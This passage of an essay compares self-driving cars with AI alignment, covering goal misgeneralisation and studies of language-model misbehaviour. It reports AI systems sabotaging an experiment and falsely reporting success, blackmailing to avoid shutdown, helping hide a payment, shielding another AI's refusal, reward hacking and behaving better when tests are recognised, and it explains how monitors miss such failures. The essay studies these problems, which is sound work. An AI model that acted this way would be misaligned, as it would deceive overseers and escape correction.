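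The first step is hard to dispute for any system that people use in an open world. It probably applies more strongly to a general-purpose AI than to a car, because driving is only one of the thousands of things people do.

The second step is too strong as stated. If U is the unseen mass and L is the most harm a single use can do, unseen situations add at most U × L to the average harm per use. For example, if one use in 100,000 is of an unseen kind and the worst outcome costs $10,000, unseen situations add at most 10 cents per use, even if the system always fails in them. Coverage protects people well in such a case, but much less when L has no clear ceiling or when future uses differ from the ones the developer sampled.

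The third step is correct, but being unable to rule out a proxy goal doesn't make one likely. Suppose a proxy goal and the intended goal call for different actions in one use out of 10,000. A system that follows the proxy perfectly gets 99.99% of uses right, and a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of showing no failure. We need experiments to find out whether training tends to produce such systems.

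### What people have concluded from driving

In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that edge cases will be a problem for medicine, virtual assistants and home robots, just as they are for cars. He wants developers to look for new methods instead of relying on more data. He wrote just after California let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco, a decision he expected to lead to an accident. Cruise's crash that October proved him right. Waymo's later record fits his argument less well, because the company greatly reduced serious crashes without solving the edge-case problem.

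Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the problem to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 as a "march of nines", in which going from 99% reliability to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. His team got through two or three nines in five years. This would explain how he could have a faultless ride in an early Waymo around 2014 and still consider self-driving far from finished 11 years later.

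The march of nines, in which each further nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, is an engineer's impression, and it is more optimistic than a heavy tail of rare situations would suggest. If a developer gained reliability only by collecting situations, each further nine would take many times as much data as the one before. The work per nine can stay constant only if something else improves, such as the size of the fleet, the engineers' tools or the system's ability to generalise.

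The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a more limited lesson in *self driving car bets* (2023). In 2016 he had bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and he lost. He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest, and he expects the same throughout machine learning. But he thinks it is a mistake to assume that reliability will hold back other uses of AI as much as it held back cars. Driving is mostly easy, and the challenge is to avoid mistakes in the rare difficult moments, whereas programmers can test their code and reconsider it before anyone uses it.

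Karpathy disagrees about software that many people depend on, where one mistake could leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Each point seems right for a different kind of software. But both are mainly about how long it takes to make a product reliable, so they are less relevant to the third step, which concerns systems that competently pursue the wrong goal.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

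Most failures in the driving record, such as Uber's fatal crash and the missed ramp closures in Phoenix, look like failures to recognise a situation or to decide what to do about it. The school bus violations come closest to a system pursuing a different aim, but the original fault lay in one feature's priorities, so they aren't a clear case of a network learning a different goal in training. The best evidence on the third step comes from much simpler systems.

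Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin. The game generated varied levels automatically, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

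The agent had kept its abilities, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from an ordinary failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may also be more dangerous, because a capable system can use its abilities to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incapable one causes.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right in all 114 runs in which it got that far, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Yet the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The two parts of the system had learned different proxies, and the coin made no noticeable difference to the predicted reward.

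Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and raising that percentage reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

This result is encouraging for data coverage, provided that the data varies in the right way. "Get the coin" and "go right" would have remained equally successful across any number of new layouts with the coin at the end, but moving the coin in a few of them made "go right" less successful. The share of displaced examples that an agent needs can be much larger than 2%, however. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

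Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few telling examples may not be enough. Suppose that pursuing the proxy costs the agent something in only a share α of the training levels, and that the score in each level runs from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so its average is at most α below the best possible score. Real training never reaches the best possible score exactly. If it accepts any agent within ε of the best, then an agent that pursues the proxy can pass whenever

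α ≤ ε.

In experiments with mazes, ordinary training produced the intended goal only when levels that distinguish it from alternatives made up about 1% of the total in one game and about 10% in two others.

Their remedy is an adversary, a program that looks for levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, it does badly wherever the cheese has moved, so the adversary gives it more of those levels. The most flexible version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. However, that version was given the exact best score for every level, which nobody has for a realistic task. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the situations that distinguish the goals,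 and a reward that is correct in them. If training never distinguishes between two goals, the agent may learn the wrong one, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in a more general setting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, which it distinguishes from goal misspecification, where the developer rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment the report describes, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. More data coverage doesn't solve that problem, because the training signal is wrong in familiar situations too.

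### Does varied training remove such behaviour from language models?

Current language models show both kinds of failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models acting as agents in simulated companies. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors, and nothing it wrote mentioned the harm. That resembles a car failing to recognise a hazard. In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro understood what its team wanted and competently worked against it. It objected to an experiment on an AI model, secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, and reported that the run had succeeded.

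Gemini secretly did something of this kind in 11 of 20 runs. Eleven other models did so once in 220 runs combined. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often such failures happen in real use.

Researchers can't test a language model by moving the coin, because they don't know which proxy to look for. Instead, they change the training data and measure how often the model misbehaves in situations like these. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes this largely to a gap in coverage. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the scenario the model acted on its own with software tools.

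They gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
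| Similar dilemmas, with more discussion of ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row shows little improvement for training so close to the test. The last row is much more encouraging, because its examples were quite unlike the test and needed only a twenty-eighth as much text as the row above. The quality of those examples mattered a great deal. Before training, the researchers had a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

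Adding more varied instructions to existing chat exercises, along with descriptions of tools the model never needed, also made its behaviour in the tests improve faster.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training close to a test can therefore improve the score without fixing the wider problem, and it makes the test less useful as a warning.

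More examples of good behaviour can even make a model behave worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training four models on well-behaved examples made them misbehave more often in the area those examples covered. After training on privacy, one small model misbehaved in 31% of the privacy tests, compared with 13% after training on safety. Broad tests of alignment showed no large change, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the problem.

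A training method can also reduce one fault while making another worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models with deliberately planted faults and trained them to give similar answers to related questions. This generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task to score well) but increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

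These studies show that the right training can greatly reduce misbehaviour in situations it didn't include. But none of them identifies a proxy as clearly as the coin experiment did, and a lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't show what goal the model has learned in the cases where it still misbehaves.

### Does broad pretraining close the gap?

Patel raised an objection to Karpathy that would weaken the comparison with cars. Much of the effort in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down a different road. Current models get much of this from pretraining on huge amounts of text and images. Using such a model in a new field might be more like taking a driverless car to a new city than building one from scratch. Karpathy was unsure how much developers got from pretraining without extra work, and said that they weren't getting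 "magical generalization completely out of the box".

Newer evidence gives Patel some support. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests than one trained with the same computing power, and its average across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three.

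In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests about other things. In driving, this would be like a car handling floods better after extra practice with school buses. But on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the score for avoiding cheating rose only from 14% to 40%, so the model apparently still cheated more often than not.

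Other results support Karpathy's caution. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers to flag harmful conversations, using data that left out seven known kinds of failure. Pretraining had probably exposed the underlying language models to many of these kinds, but the classifiers caught only 39% of these failures on average.

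In one example, every call to a software tool in the training data had succeeded, and all those conversations were labeled "safe". The classifier then passed a conversation in which an assistant lied about a failed call. It had learned a misleading cue, much like the driving networks with causal confusion. Adding detectors for unfamiliar input raised the share of failures caught to 45%, a bigger gain than the researchers got from a classifier 20 times as large.

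Training may also transfer less to situations further from the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines models that misbehave in many areas after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. In all 12 settings tested, the training affected responses less when prompts were further from the training examples, as measured by the model's internal activity. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, it will be weakest in the long-tail situations that matter here, because they are least like the training data.

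Pretraining can also supply the wrong behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it absorbed earlier, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that ended with identical alignment training but came to hold different values, because they had first trained on different documents about how they should behave. The final training data was compatible with both sets of values, so it didn't determine which set a model would adopt.

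Broad pretraining helps, but nobody can yet predict which untested situations it will help with. Developers can find out only by testing, which works for cars because a failure in one situation usually does limited harm.

### One failure in a million uses

An AI system that fails once in a million uses will fail 1,000 times a day if people use it a billion times a day. If each failure wastes an hour, the total loss is trivial compared with the value of the other uses. Most road crashes are similarly separate and limited in scale. Even a terrible robotaxi crash is unlikely to kill more than a few people, so a low average crash rate is a reasonable target.

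Now suppose the failures have a common trigger that occurs on one day in 1,000 and causes a million failures each time. The average is still 1,000 a day, but a three-month trial has a 91% chance of showing no failures. Driverless cars have had mild versions of this problem, as when the power cut in San Francisco stranded many of them at once. Waymo could suspend its service within hours. It would be harder to withdraw an AI system that thousands of companies had built into their work, and some of the damage might already have spread.

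Failures can also be correlated between a system and whatever checks it, as when rain blinds two perception systems at once. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had obeyed its operator. They told the judges that developers would use a "non-compliant" label to train away the AI's refusal to do something objectionable. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly labelled about 17% of the cases compliant, even though it could have declined to answer. When the researchers reversed the consequences of the labels, the rate fell to 3% or less. GPT-5.5 and models from several other companies showed no such drop. A second AI system adds little protection if it shares the first one's objections.

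The average failure rate is least informative about irreversible failures. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses, and one in a million of those failures is irreversible, such as an attack that permanently destroys a national health service's records. At a billion uses a day, an irreversible failure would happen about once in 1,000 days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the developer would need 3 trillion uses without such a failure, or more than eight years of full operation. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000 days, a trial of that length would cause about three such failures.

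### Systems that can recognise a test

A driverless car doesn't behave differently because it is being tested, so its developer can treat test miles as a sample of future miles, as long as the software and the conditions stay similar. This assumption doesn't hold if an AI system can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each.

Current models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a blackmail rate of 0% in Anthropic's original scenario. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 7%. The suppression may have had other effects too, so 7% is not an estimate of the model's blackmail rate in real use. But the result shows that a perfect test score can depend partly on the model recognising the test.

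Test results can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose that, in a certain kind of situation, a model misbehaves in 7% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 1% of tests as real, 10,000 tests will show about seven incidents, a hundredth of the real rate. If it classifies every test correctly, the developer will see no incidents, however many tests they run. The rule of three still gives an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour, but only for behaviour in tests.

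Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight. Developers can also check a random sample of real use, which avoids the artificial look of a test scenario. But this finds failures only after they have happened, and a model that hides its actions may also hide them from the reviewer.

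### The more hopeful reading of driving

Driving also supports a more optimistic conclusion. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, even though the company never covered every situation and the cars still fail in some new ones. Waymo trained them on a great deal of data, limited where they could go, gave them a way to stop, and corrected faults as they appeared, and nobody had to prove that they would behave well everywhere.

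AI developers can similarly restrict what a system is allowed to do, require human approval for risky actions, monitor its work and withdraw a bad version. Some of this is easier than for cars, because people can check a draft or rerun a program before anything depends on it. The results from Anthropic and OpenAI also suggest that good training can carry over to situations it didn't include. The people an AI system replaces also make mistakes, so perfection is usually the wrong standard.

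This reading is convincing when somebody can notice a failure and undo it, and it is a good reason not to treat incomplete coverage as proof that a system is unsafe. It is less convincing for a system that acts for long periods with little supervision. Koopman makes the related point that collecting data and fixing faults as they appeared may have been enough when car fleets were small, as it was in early aviation, but that aircraft would never have become as safe as they are if engineers had always waited for a crash.

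The fallback is the weakest part of the comparison. A robotaxi has no reason to avoid pulling over. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini could have refused openly, which would have been equally safe, but it concealed what it had done and admitted it only when a team member asked direct questions. To rely on feedback and fallback for such a system, a developer would need evidence that it stops when told to and reports its own failures, even when it objects to the task.
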